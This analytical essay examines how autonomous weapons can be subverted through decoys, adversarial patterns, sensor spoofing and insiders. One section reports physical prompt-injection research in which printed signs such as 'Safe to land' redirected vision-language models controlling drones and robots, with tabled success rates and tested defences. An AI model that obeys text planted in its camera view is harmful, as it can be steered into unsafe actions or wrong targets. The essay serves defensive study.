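Whether a weapon is protected against a pulse may depend more on its price than on its autonomy. Fraunhofer INT points out that manufacturers develop drone electronics mainly for civilians and design them only for the field strengths permitted in public places. Proper shielding, filters and connectors add weight, which shortens the flight or shrinks the warhead, and the protected weapon has to be tested. An army can justify this for a million-dollar cruise missile, but probably not for a $350 drone that it expects to lose, even though one pulse could bring down dozens of unprotected drones.

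## Can decoys and altered appearances fool the sensors?

An enemy who can't tamper with a weapon can still control much of what its sensors detect. They can set out decoys, cover real targets with camouflage nets, or put an adversarial pattern on a tank to change how a model scores it. They can also use bright light, false echoes or sound to interfere with the sensors themselves.

### Decoys and camouflage

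A decoy has to reproduce whatever the sensor measures. An ordinary camera overhead records mostly a tank's outline, colour and shadow, which wood and paint can imitate. A thermal camera measures heat, so the decoy needs something warm where the engine would be. Radar responds strongly to metal surfaces and corners, so a wooden tank needs those too. Each extra type of sensor the decoy has to fool makes it more expensive and slower to build.

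A decoy that looks real may still fail because it doesn't behave like the real object. In August 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said an inflatable F-35 alone would fool nobody, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). He asked how a decoy could mimic a "pattern of life", presumably the crews, fuel trucks and flights that surround a real aircraft.

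Camouflage hides the features a sensor needs, or adds ones that don't belong. A net can break up a tank's outline, but the engine still gives off heat, and the tank usually has to leave the net to do anything useful.

Both armies in Ukraine use decoys to draw fire and waste the enemy's ammunition, according to Business Insider's *Russia's fake tanks in Ukraine aren't always convincing* (2023). The best-known attempt to count hits on decoys comes from an earlier war.

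### Kosovo in 1999

NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days in 1999. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out four counts of the army's losses:

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence leaders, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
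| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

For NATO's September figures, a team checked each crew's report against at least one other source, such as cockpit video, satellite pictures or wreckage. The team could not confirm about half of the reports. It found 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2 per cent.

The Independent gives a fuller breakdown for tanks and self-propelled guns. Of 181 reported strikes, investigators found wreckage for 26 and confirmed another 67 from several sources. Nineteen were duplicates, nine had hit decoys, and 60 could not be confirmed. Excluding the duplicates, decoys account for 9 of 162 strikes, or 6 per cent. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 69 of 162, or 43 per cent. It could be even higher, because cockpit video of a bomb hitting a good decoy can be mistaken for confirmation of a hit on a tank.

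The Independent, by contrast, reported that Serbian troops protected a bridge by building a fake one out of plastic sheeting 300 metres away, which NATO "destroyed" many times. They also built fake tanks from black logs and old lorry wheels, and these supposedly took many more hits than the real ones. The newspaper doesn't give a count of the hits. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if pilots kept hitting the same few decoys, since NATO logged hits on vehicles within two nautical miles of each other as multiple strikes.

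The scarcity of wrecks doesn't settle the matter either. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* describes a 400-mile tour of Kosovo on which its reporter saw only seven damaged, destroyed or abandoned military vehicles. But the Serbs had used about a hundred heavy transporters to take tanks away before NATO's survey team arrived. The Serbian general's figures are no more reliable, since the reporter quotes him as admitting the loss of seven tanks and Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as admitting 13. The magazine's writer had advised the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, so she wasn't neutral in the dispute.

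Decoys drew at least 25 strikes from human pilots, and probably more, but nobody has shown that they drew most of the pilots' strikes. A decoy can also help without being hit, if a pilot uses fuel and time examining it.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels, a Russian air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Tyres later appeared on other aircraft, including Tu-160 bombers and an Su-34 strike aircraft. Russia has never explained them, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*

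Some observers thought the tyres might shield the aircraft from small explosions. The War Zone thought the tyres were more likely meant to defeat image matching, in which a missile compares its camera view with stored pictures of the target. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow missiles, which use an infrared camera in the last part of their flight. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests a layer of tyres could break up the heat pattern that such a missile uses to identify its target.

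Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, made the only official comment of substance on 13 September 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she called tyres on an aircraft's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that causes difficulty for many computer-vision models. She didn't mention Russia or missiles in that passage, and she gave no figures, although the War Zone's headline says that the US military had confirmed the purpose of the Russian tyres. She described a weakness of models that search overhead pictures, so her comment makes the War Zone's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

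Tyres have been seen on aircraft, but their effect on missiles is still only a claim. Testing it would require comparing attacks on covered and uncovered aircraft, and no one has published such a comparison. SlashGear says the tyres failed to protect aircraft in the Operation Spiderweb raid, but human operators picked the final targets, so the raid didn't test whether tyres disrupt image matching.

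The same caution applies to the silhouettes of bombers that Russia painted on the tarmac at Engels and to the dark paint on some ships of its Black Sea Fleet. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* says the paint was very likely meant to break up a ship's outline so the missile couldn't match it, but qualifies this with "at least that's the idea".

### Five decoys for every target

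A weapon doesn't have to be very gullible for decoys to absorb most of its attacks. Suppose it accepts a real target with probability a and a decoy with probability d, and there are k decoys for each real target. If it is equally likely to come across any of them, the share of its attacks that hit real targets is

P = a / (a + kd)

With five decoys per target, a 90 per cent chance of accepting a target and a 60 per cent chance of accepting a decoy,

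P = 0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.23

so only 23 per cent of attacks hit real targets. Halving the acceptance of decoys to 30 per cent gives

P = 0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.375

or 37.5 per cent. The army now spends 2.7 munitions on each real target instead of 4.3. That is a useful saving, but most attacks still hit decoys. To make half its attacks hit real targets, the weapon would have to accept only 18 per cent of decoys.

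The enemy can bring the improved weapon back down to 23 per cent by doubling the number of decoys to ten per target. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether a better sensor costs more than five extra plywood decoys per target.

The usual way to make a weapon accept fewer decoys is to require a higher confidence score, but this also makes it reject some real targets. If the stricter setting cut acceptance to 30 per cent of decoys and 60 per cent of real targets, only 29 per cent of attacks would hit real targets, and the weapon would pass over four in ten tanks.

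### Patterns made for the model

People judge a decoy by whether it looks like a tank, but a recognition model works from pixel values, so a pattern that means nothing to a person can greatly change the result. An attacker can use a pattern that lowers the score for "tank" or raises the score for something else, without needing a backdoor.

For a pattern to work in the open, it has to survive changes of distance, angle and light. In textbook form, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises

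E_t [ s(x, δ, t) ]

where x is the object, t a set of viewing conditions, s the model's score for "tank" and E_t the average over those conditions. A pattern that suits one photograph perfectly may do nothing a second later, when the drone has moved.

Distance severely limits how well patterns can fool airborne cameras, because very little of their detail is visible from high up. Suppose a camera's image is 4,000 pixels wide and its field of view is 60 degrees. From a height of 1 km, it covers a strip about 1,155 metres wide, so each pixel covers about 29 cm and a one-metre pattern is between three and four pixels across. From 100 metres, the same pattern is about 35 pixels across. Patterns are therefore more of a threat to a small drone close to its target than to a camera high above, unless they cover the whole vehicle.

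Li and colleagues list 29 adversarial attacks on visual perception, published between 2017 and 2026. Twenty of them assume that the attacker has full access to the model, which an enemy might get from a captured weapon but otherwise lacks. They class 14 as physical attacks, which alter something in the scene instead of the image file. They list "real-world data" as test material for only four of those 14. For another four, they list only a driving simulator or game engine, including a 2018 camouflage attack that used a game engine. Two attacks on programs that track a moving object were tested partly on aerial video, but the researchers altered the video's pixels, not anything on the ground.

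Some physical attacks do work. In 2020 researchers altered a 35 mph sign with a piece of tape, and a Tesla accelerated towards 85 mph. The tape fooled the car's Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system, according to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023). A road sign is an easy case, though, because it is flat and always faces the traffic.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper, Wilson and Donnelly write that adversaries now place such patterns on or near military equipment. They don't name a place, a vehicle or an attack that failed because of such a pattern, so their claim is weaker evidence than the satellite pictures of tyres.

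### Signs that the weapon can read

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and written instructions as input and answers in words. Because the model can also read text in the pictures, someone can try to give it instructions by placing a sign in the robot's view. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether such a sign could override a robot's task.

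The researchers first had a language model suggest short phrases and tried them on the robot's model. They then searched for the combination of wording and colours that worked across many pictures, since an attacker seldom knows exactly what the camera will show. The targets were GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. In the flying tasks, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing or pick out a particular police car. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. They had used none of these pictures to design the sign.

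| Task and kind of test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof, simulated | GPT-4o | 0 | 71.4 |
| | InternVL2.5 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone finds a police car, simulated | GPT-4o | 0 | 91.0 |
| | InternVL2.5 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Car in traffic, sign added to street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.9 |
| | InternVL2.5 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Small ground robot, printed sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 |
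| | InternVL2.5 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Small ground robot, printed sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3 | 92.5 |
| | InternVL2.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

Even without a sign, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer in a third of the street scenes, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The model that was better at reading was easier to mislead. In one of the robot trials, GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then instructed the robot to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

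The attack still worked when the sign was printed on paper. It succeeded slightly more often against GPT-4o on the real robot than in the street photographs, and about as often against InternVL2.5, though the comparison isn't exact because the robot was driving towards a nearby obstacle indoors. Burbano and colleagues say that pixel-level patterns, by contrast, often fail under real-world noise. Printed signs probably hold up better because large letters remain legible in poor light. The attack was tested on drones only in simulation. In a continuous flight simulation, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted the drone to a hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs, although it had always chosen the safe one without the sign.

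The wording of a sign mattered most, but its colours could matter too. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, and the best colours raised this to 72.8 per cent. A sign designed for one view succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that view, but only 48 per cent on new scenes. In individual examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

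An enemy would face obstacles that the researchers didn't, because the researchers could query the target model beforehand and assumed that the attacker knew its standing instructions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) pursues a more practical attack and faults two earlier ones for depending on the user's question. A weapon whose model only sorts pictures into "tank" and "truck" has no instructions for a sign to override, but it may still be open to a simpler trick. Researchers got an image-recognition program to classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a paper label reading "iPod" to the apple, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

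Simple defences against signs worked well in a test on sorting robots. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 written attacks in three scene layouts, with three ways of phrasing the robot's orders. Adding a warning to the model's instructions was 75 to 100 per cent effective, depending on the model. A second verification stage was 85 to 100 per cent effective, and covering all text in the picture before the model received it was 100 per cent effective.

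Masking text to protect a weapon from misleading labels would also hide "PRESS" on a journalist's vest and "AMBULANCE" on a van. A better rule would let text stop an attack but never start one. The enemy could then write "AMBULANCE" on its trucks, so protecting people entitled to the marking would mean sparing some real targets.

### Dazzling, false echoes and sound

Interfering with the sensor itself can work whatever the target looks like. A camera pixel collects light until it is full, after which more light makes no difference. A laser shone into the lens can fill enough pixels to hide the scene, and light scattering inside the lens spreads the glare. Keeping the beam on the lens of a moving drone is hard, and the beam may reveal the laser operator's position. A filter that blocks the laser's colour helps if the designer knows that colour. A visible laser has little effect on a thermal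 camera because the camera's lens is usually made of a material that blocks visible light.

Radar and lidar, which uses laser pulses, measure distance by timing an echo:

r = ct / 2

where t is the time between pulse and echo. A device that picks up the pulse and sends back a copy one microsecond late creates an object that seems to be 150 metres farther away. Making it appear closer is harder, because the false echo has to leave before the pulse arrives. If the sensor varies its pulses unpredictably, the enemy can't prepare that early reply. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, note that false lidar signals can impair a robot's detection of obstacles. They also point out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure.

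Sound can disturb a gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation. The cheap gyroscopes in small drones contain a tiny vibrating weight, and rotation slightly changes how the weight moves. Sound at the weight's natural frequency can also change its movement, so the gyroscope registers a turn that isn't happening. The flight computer then corrects for the false turn, much as the helicopter at White Sands corrected for false GPS movement. The main limit is range. In open air, sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles, so a loudspeaker that disturbs a gyroscope from 10 cm would need 10,000 times the power to do so from 10 metres. Padding around the sensor reduces the effect further, but it takes up some space and traps some heat.

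### Judging the counter-measures

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, is the best general defence against decoys, but how well it works depends on how the software combines the readings. Suppose the weapon in the earlier example gets a thermal camera that accepts 90 per cent of real targets and 30 per cent of decoys, and the two sensors' errors are independent. If both sensors must accept an object, the weapon accepts 81 per cent of targets and 18 per cent of decoys, and 47 per cent of its attacks hit real targets. If either sensor is enough, it accepts 99 per cent of targets but 72 per cent of decoys, and only 22 per cent of its attacks hit real targets, slightly worse than with the original camera alone.

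Many systems instead combine the sensors' scores. Wilson and Donnelly describe software that locks on once the combined score passes a threshold. If the average must exceed 0.75, a camera score of 0.99 and a thermal score of 0.55 are enough for an attack, so a very convincing painted decoy can draw fire despite its missing heat. Li and colleagues list the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems. The assumption that the sensors err independently can also fail, because an enemy can fool both by putting a heater in the decoy.

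A weapon that circles can check a target over time by comparing views from several angles, looking for a shadow that moves with the sun, or waiting for the object to drive off. If three looks were independent and all had to agree, 40 per cent of attacks in the example would hit real targets instead of 23 per cent. In practice, a weapon fooled by a plywood tank on the first look is likely to be fooled again on the third. Repeated looks should work better against patterns that fool the sensor only from some angles. They would probably do little against signs, since the simulated drone kept choosing the wrong roof as its height and angle changed. Waiting also drains the battery and gives defenders time to shoot, and it may not distinguish a decoy from a real tank, because many real tanks stay parked all day.

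Robust training adds decoys, odd camouflage and adversarial patterns to the training images. It works best against tricks the developer already knows about. Moore complained that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the day after. Her command therefore planned a competition for tools that let soldiers label new pictures and retrain a model without an engineer, and chose five companies from about 100 applicants. Such tools would shorten the delay, but they would also let hurried people in the field change the training data, which would weaken the controls against poisoning.

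A weapon designed to refuse when uncertain doesn't attack if its confidence is low or the picture differs too much from its training images. This prevents some attacks on unfamiliar objects, but a good decoy looks like a real target, and an adversarial pattern can produce a high confidence score. The enemy can also exploit refusal by making real targets look unfamiliar. If tyres laid on a bomber make it unrecognisable, for example, the weapon flies past it. Refusal is still worth having because it prevents some wrongful attacks.

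Human confirmation complements these checks because people and models make different mistakes. Most people would recognise that a sign telling a drone to land on a cluttered roof is absurd, and they would not mistake a car with a patterned sticker for a rock. People are much less reliable at spotting good decoys, as the pilots over Kosovo found. If a person in the example rejected half of the decoys that the software accepted, and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the real targets, 36 per cent of attacks would hit real targets. Confirmation also needs a working link and enough time for the person to study the picture, and it adds little if the person approves every suggestion within two seconds.

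### When deception endangers protected people

A munition wasted on a decoy still explodes where the decoy stands. An army that puts fake tanks between apartment blocks draws fire onto the residents, whether or not it intends to.

Deception can also make a drone mistake something innocent for its target. In the police-car experiment, the researchers put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, and the drone's software selected that car to follow. If an armed drone selected targets this way, anyone able to attach a label to a car's roof, where the owner might not notice it, could make that car a target.

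Successful camouflage can gradually widen the range of civilian objects that a weapon accepts as targets, as its owner retrains the model to counter each disguise. If an enemy disguises rocket launchers as farm lorries, the owner will want the model to accept things that look like farm lorries, and some of those will be real farm lorries.

Failing to detect a person can be as dangerous as detecting a target that isn't there. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a UNIDIR report on data problems in military systems, described to Popular Science a hypothetical case in which false data causes a reconnaissance drone to rate an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on that rating wouldn't necessarily know it was wrong, or have time to check. Systems can also make mistakes without an enemy's interference. In October 2020 a military sensor company demonstrated software that it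 said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

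## Can an adversary work through the people behind the weapon?

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but people still write its software, load its cryptographic keys and decide where it may operate. An adversary who can trick, bribe or frighten one of them may not need to defeat the weapon's technical defenses.

Two entries in Nyagudi's list concern people. One is attacks on programmers and commanders, which "can be physical or mental". He doesn't explain the terms, but burning down an engineer's workshop would be physical, and blackmail or deception would be mental. The other is implanted sabotage that causes "credibility problems" among the weapon's users and owners, who may then leave a working weapon unused.

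Nyagudi also warns that a weapon usually can't detect threats that arise within itself. A bribed engineer who signs its updates would be one such threat.

### The GhostShell campaign

In June 2026, security researchers described a campaign against people who build, buy and operate Ukrainian drones. The attackers, whom the researchers call GhostShell, distributed files that seemed to come from Besomar, a Ukrainian maker of interceptor drones. Rankiteo's *Besomar*, a repost of a trade article, credits the original report to Synaptic and dates the campaign's start to February 2026 or earlier.

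The bait was an archive of PDF documents about drone hardware, charging stations and procurement. While the victim read what looked like a set-up guide, flaws in the archive software let a hidden program install itself and download others. These could capture the screen and run commands, according to OffSeq. SOC Prime's *GhostShell (MB-0009)* (2026) says the attackers also used Vidar, a program that steals browser passwords and data from messaging apps.

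A procurement officer can't change a drone's flight software, but knows who supplies each part and when it will arrive. A stolen e-mail account also makes it easier to deceive the next target. The Record reports that in an earlier campaign with drone-themed bait, hackers sent their messages from accounts they had already broken into. 24 Kanal notes that stolen drawings or settings for interceptor drones could help Russia develop countermeasures quickly.

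The published accounts describe espionage. None reports that GhostShell altered a drone, and none gives the number of victims. Rankiteo lists Besomar as an affected organisation and considers data theft likely, but the attackers could imitate the company's documents without entering its network.

Researchers first attributed the malware to UAC-0226, a group that Ukraine's computer emergency team had been following since 2025. The mistake is understandable, because Trend Micro found UAC-0226 exploiting one of the same flaws in WinRAR, a popular archive program. But several other groups exploit that flaw too, so its use can't identify the attacker. The researchers later distinguished GhostShell from UAC-0226 by its private digital certificates and custom encryption, which are harder to fake than the language of a document.

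Those features are good evidence that the same people carried out these attacks, but they don't show who those people work for. The case against Russia rests mainly on the choice of targets. OffSeq writes that the targeting "strongly suggests" a Russian operation, but notes that the analysts avoid attribution based on signs that are easy to forge. SOC Prime calls GhostShell a newly tracked cluster and names no state. 24 Kanal goes furthest, saying the trail clearly leads to Russian intelligence services. Russia is the obvious suspect, but nobody has publicly tied the campaign to a particular agency.

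Other cases are just as hard to attribute. DomainTools Investigations' *Phishing Campaign Targets Defense and Aerospace Firms Linked to Ukraine Conflict* (2025) describes fake login pages that imitated arms makers, including Ukraine's largest, but does not attribute them to anyone. Cyble examined a document aimed at drone specialists in the Belarusian air force. The methods resembled those of Sandworm, a Russian group, but Cyble also considered that someone might have chosen the bait to mislead investigators.

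AI makes such deception easier. *Google Ties Suspected Russian Actor to CANFAIL Malware Attacks on Ukrainian Orgs* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a relatively unskilled group with a growing interest in manufacturers with drone ties. The group used language models to research victims, write bait and answer basic technical questions. A security company quoted by The Hacker News (2026) warns that attackers who keep rewriting their tools with AI will also be harder to group by technical traces, the method researchers used to tell GhostShell apart.

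### Insiders, bribes and threats

Phishing gives an outsider some of an employee's access, but an employee already has all of it and also knows which checks colleagues skip when they are busy. A programmer could weaken the rule that keeps a weapon inside its permitted area, and a mission planner could enlarge that area.

The best-documented case of patient infiltration involved civilian software. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years, while other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed its tired volunteer maintainer to share control. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way into computers that installed the new version. A Microsoft engineer discovered it within weeks because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The pressure on the maintainer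 is an example of a "mental" attack on a programmer. A weapons maker could vet all its own staff and still depend on software maintained by a volunteer like this one.

Coercion can turn a loyal employee into an insider threat, even one who passed every check when hired. An adversary may threaten the employee's relatives in occupied territory, buy up their debts or blackmail them over an affair.

Attackers also target factories directly. In June 2026 someone threw petrol bombs at a factory in France belonging to Delair, which supplies drones to Ukraine, according to 24 Kanal. French authorities later detained a Belarusian citizen accused of spying on secret projects. The same article cites a RUSI estimate that about 20 per cent of the targets of Russian sabotage in Europe are defence companies and critical infrastructure. A fire delays deliveries and may frighten skilled people into leaving,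 though it doesn't subvert a weapon.

### A sound weapon with the wrong objective

A loyal commander can still misdirect a weapon. On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at. According to the American account, which China has never accepted, the CIA had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency nearby but got its location wrong. The agency's director told Congress that the databases used to check targets didn't contain the embassy's correct location.

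There is no evidence that an enemy planted that error, but an enemy could try to plant one like it. They might feed a double agent a false address, stage radio traffic from an empty building, or alter a map database through a stolen account. The operator would then use a valid key to load the wrong area into a loitering munition, which would search it as designed. Nyagudi lists respect for commanding authority and the justification of a mission among the military concepts that are hard to put into software. A weapon can check that an order is authentic and within its limits, but it has little basis for judging whether the reason behind the order is true.

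Asking for several reports helps only if they have different origins. Suppose each of three reports has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If they are independent, the chance that all three are false is

0.1³ = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If two of them merely repeat the third, it is still one in ten. Deception often works by making one false story reach the commander along several routes.

Nyagudi suggests putting advanced AI in the command centre to ask awkward questions that a subordinate might not raise, such as what happens if the main assumption is wrong. This could interrupt groupthink. But the AI would need information from outside the poisoned reports. Otherwise it could only check whether the reports were consistent, and a good deception would pass that check. The AI would also be another system for an adversary to corrupt.

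### When suspicion is enough

Armies have deliberately undermined enemy soldiers' confidence in their weapons. During the Vietnam War, American special forces slipped doctored cartridges into communist ammunition stocks in an operation called Eldest Son. The cartridges blew up the rifle and could kill the person firing it. Forged documents blamed poor Chinese manufacturing. The operation could never have destroyed many rifles, and its main purpose was to make soldiers distrust their weapons and their supplier. It also created a risk for the Americans, who had to warn their own troops against firing captured guns.

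Buyers can come to distrust a weapon that no one has sabotaged. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and Europeans began to ask whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The F-35 has a pilot and is not an autonomous weapon, but its buyers also depend on software they can't fully inspect. The head of communications at Hensoldt, a German company that supplies radars for the rival Eurofighter, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour, but he offered no proof. He added that blocking the aircraft's mission-planning system would be a much easier way to ground it.

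The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there is no kill switch. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the aircraft. Switzerland's defence ministry ruled out any remote blocking, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 is not remote-controlled.

These replies addressed the secret switch more directly than they addressed dependence. An F-35 can take off without American permission, but its owner relies on the United States for software updates, spare parts and much of the data that helps the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If these stopped arriving, the fleet would become less capable over weeks or months. This dependence is well established, but there is no public evidence for the alleged switch. One reason to doubt that anyone would build such a switch is that an enemy who discovered it could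 ground the American fleet too.

The dispute didn't ground any aircraft, but it affected how governments talked about buying them. Portugal's defence minister cited the predictability of allies when he questioned the F-35 as a replacement for his country's F-16s. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s, although a trade dispute with Washington also played a part. A better example of suspicion taking equipment out of use is the Bundeswehr, which grounded its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution.

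### Why a clean inspection doesn't settle it

One hidden switch, once found, proves that sabotage took place. A search that finds nothing only makes it less likely. Suppose an army thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a weapon contains a hidden switch, and its inspectors would find one 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, and false alarms never occur, the remaining probability is

0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.021

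or about 2 per cent. A second inspection with an equally good, independent method would lower it to about 0.8 per cent. Repeating the first inspection might not lower it at all, because the inspectors would miss the same thing again.

A manufacturer's denial is even weaker evidence, since a dishonest manufacturer would issue one too. Source code is more informative, but the United States has been reluctant to share the F-35's. An owner could also operate the weapon for a month while disconnected from the manufacturer. This would show how much the weapon depends on outside support, but wouldn't reveal a switch that waits for a secret signal.

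An adversary can spread a rumour about a weapon with almost no effort, while answering it takes months of inspection. The rumour works best if the weapon already fails occasionally for ordinary reasons, because every crash then seems to confirm it.

### Checks on people and their work

Background checks on staff can reveal debts, false identities and undeclared foreign contacts before someone gets access. They are worth doing for the few people who can sign software or change targets. They are weaker against later coercion, and they don't stop an honest employee from opening a malicious PDF that looks genuine. Repeating the checks covers some of the later risk, but it intrudes on private lives and takes time that a drone company in urgent need of engineers may not have. Suspicion based on nationality can also drive away people with useful skills while missing a local who needs money.

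Two-person approval means that nobody can change code or a mission alone. Imagine that 200 people can change a weapon's software, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of being corrupt and attempting one malicious change. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent. If an honest reviewer catches 70 per cent of such changes, the chance that one gets through falls to about 6 per cent. If the reviewer is in a hurry and catches only 10 per cent, it is still over 16 per cent. The second person's attention therefore matters far more than the second signature. At the front, waiting for another officer may also mean losing the target, so an army could require two people to enlarge the target area but let one person shrink it or cancel the attack.

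Requiring two people to approve a target does little against false intelligence if both read the same report. The second person should check the target against a separate source, such as a new reconnaissance image, rather than the first person's summary.

Separation of duties divides a task so that no single person controls all of it. For example, the programmer who writes a change can't sign the release, and the officer who proposes a target can't edit the database used to check it. An attacker then has to corrupt several people or steal several accounts. Large manufacturers have enough staff to fill the separate roles, but a workshop of five engineers doesn't. People in small teams also tend to share passwords when a colleague is away, which lets one person perform several roles.

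Tamper-evident logs record who changed what. In a common design, each entry mᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

where H is a hash function like the one used for signed updates. Anyone who alters entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the owner has to keep copies of recent fingerprints on another computer. Copying them quickly is important. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia-linked cyber spies target Ukraine's war crimes investigations, military aid routes*, describes a group called Gorbag that steals files fast and then removes traces of its malware.

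A log can't show whether an account was used by its owner willingly, by its owner under threat, or by a thief, and it doesn't prevent the first wrongful strike. But it narrows an investigation to particular changes, which can spare an army from grounding all its weapons, and it discourages insiders who expect colleagues to read it. Storing the log costs much less than paying people to read it.

Disclosing an incident promptly is the main way to restore lost confidence. Users need to know which versions are affected, how to check their own equipment and who has verified the repair. The GhostShell researchers published technical traces that other organisations could look for, and SOC Prime turned them into detection rules. No such traces are public for the Quantum Systems attack.

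Disclosure tells attackers what the defenders have found and may alarm users about a weapon that works. An army can limit these risks by warning affected units at once and publishing details after they have repaired their systems. Waiting too long is risky, because if the news leaks first, even an accurate statement looks like an excuse. In a dispute like the one over the F-35, where there is no incident to disclose, governments would gain more by stating exactly which updates, parts and data they need from the supplier and how long they could operate without them.

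## Does more autonomy make a weapon harder to subvert?

An army that distrusts its radio links and the people at the controls may let the weapon operate without them. This blocks some attacks completely. Jamming can't stop a weapon that doesn't need a link, and nobody can send false commands to one with no receiver for them. Vignard notes that some people treat jamming as an argument for more autonomy, because an arsenal of autonomous weapons would be more resilient. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015), a philosopher's article on autonomous weapons and surrender, calls the ability to work without communications perhaps their main advantage over remotely operated weapons.

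CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, was an early weapon of this kind. It was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. The risk of hitting the wrong target was extremely low, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, wrote for CNAS, a Washington think tank. There was nothing civilian at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, so CAPTOR had a simpler job than most weapons.

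### Nyagudi's five rules

Nyagudi calls this approach an isolation policy and sets out five rules. In plainer words:

1. Nobody can operate, reset or control the weapon through mainstream networks, media or protocols.
2. Reports travel only one way, from the weapon to the command centre.
3. The weapon encrypts its reports with one-time keys that its owner has chosen in advance.
4. The weapon relies as little as possible on data links that an enemy could degrade.
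5. The designers keep the blueprints away from the internet.

The fifth rule would have helped against thefts like those in the GhostShell campaign. The third rule limits what an enemy can learn from a captured weapon, because that weapon's keys don't unlock any other weapon's reports.

One-way reporting protects the weapon but not the command centre, which now has a receiver to defend. An enemy who captures a weapon with a working transmitter could use the transmitter to send false or malformed reports to the centre's computers.

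The rules are also hard to reconcile with Nyagudi's plan to have a command centre solve the hardest problems, because the answers would have to reach the weapon over an incoming link. He concedes a different problem, that isolation may conflict with open architectures, which are published designs that let equipment from different makers work together.

### More software, more flaws

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites estimates that ordinary software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most are probably harmless. NASA's engineers removed practically every error from the space shuttle's software, but it had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers their method unworkable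 for much larger programs.

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that autonomy itself makes a weapon's software larger. He is responding to the claim that robots could obey the laws of war better than frightened or exhausted soldiers. To do this, a robot would have to work out which consequences of an attack matter, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem.

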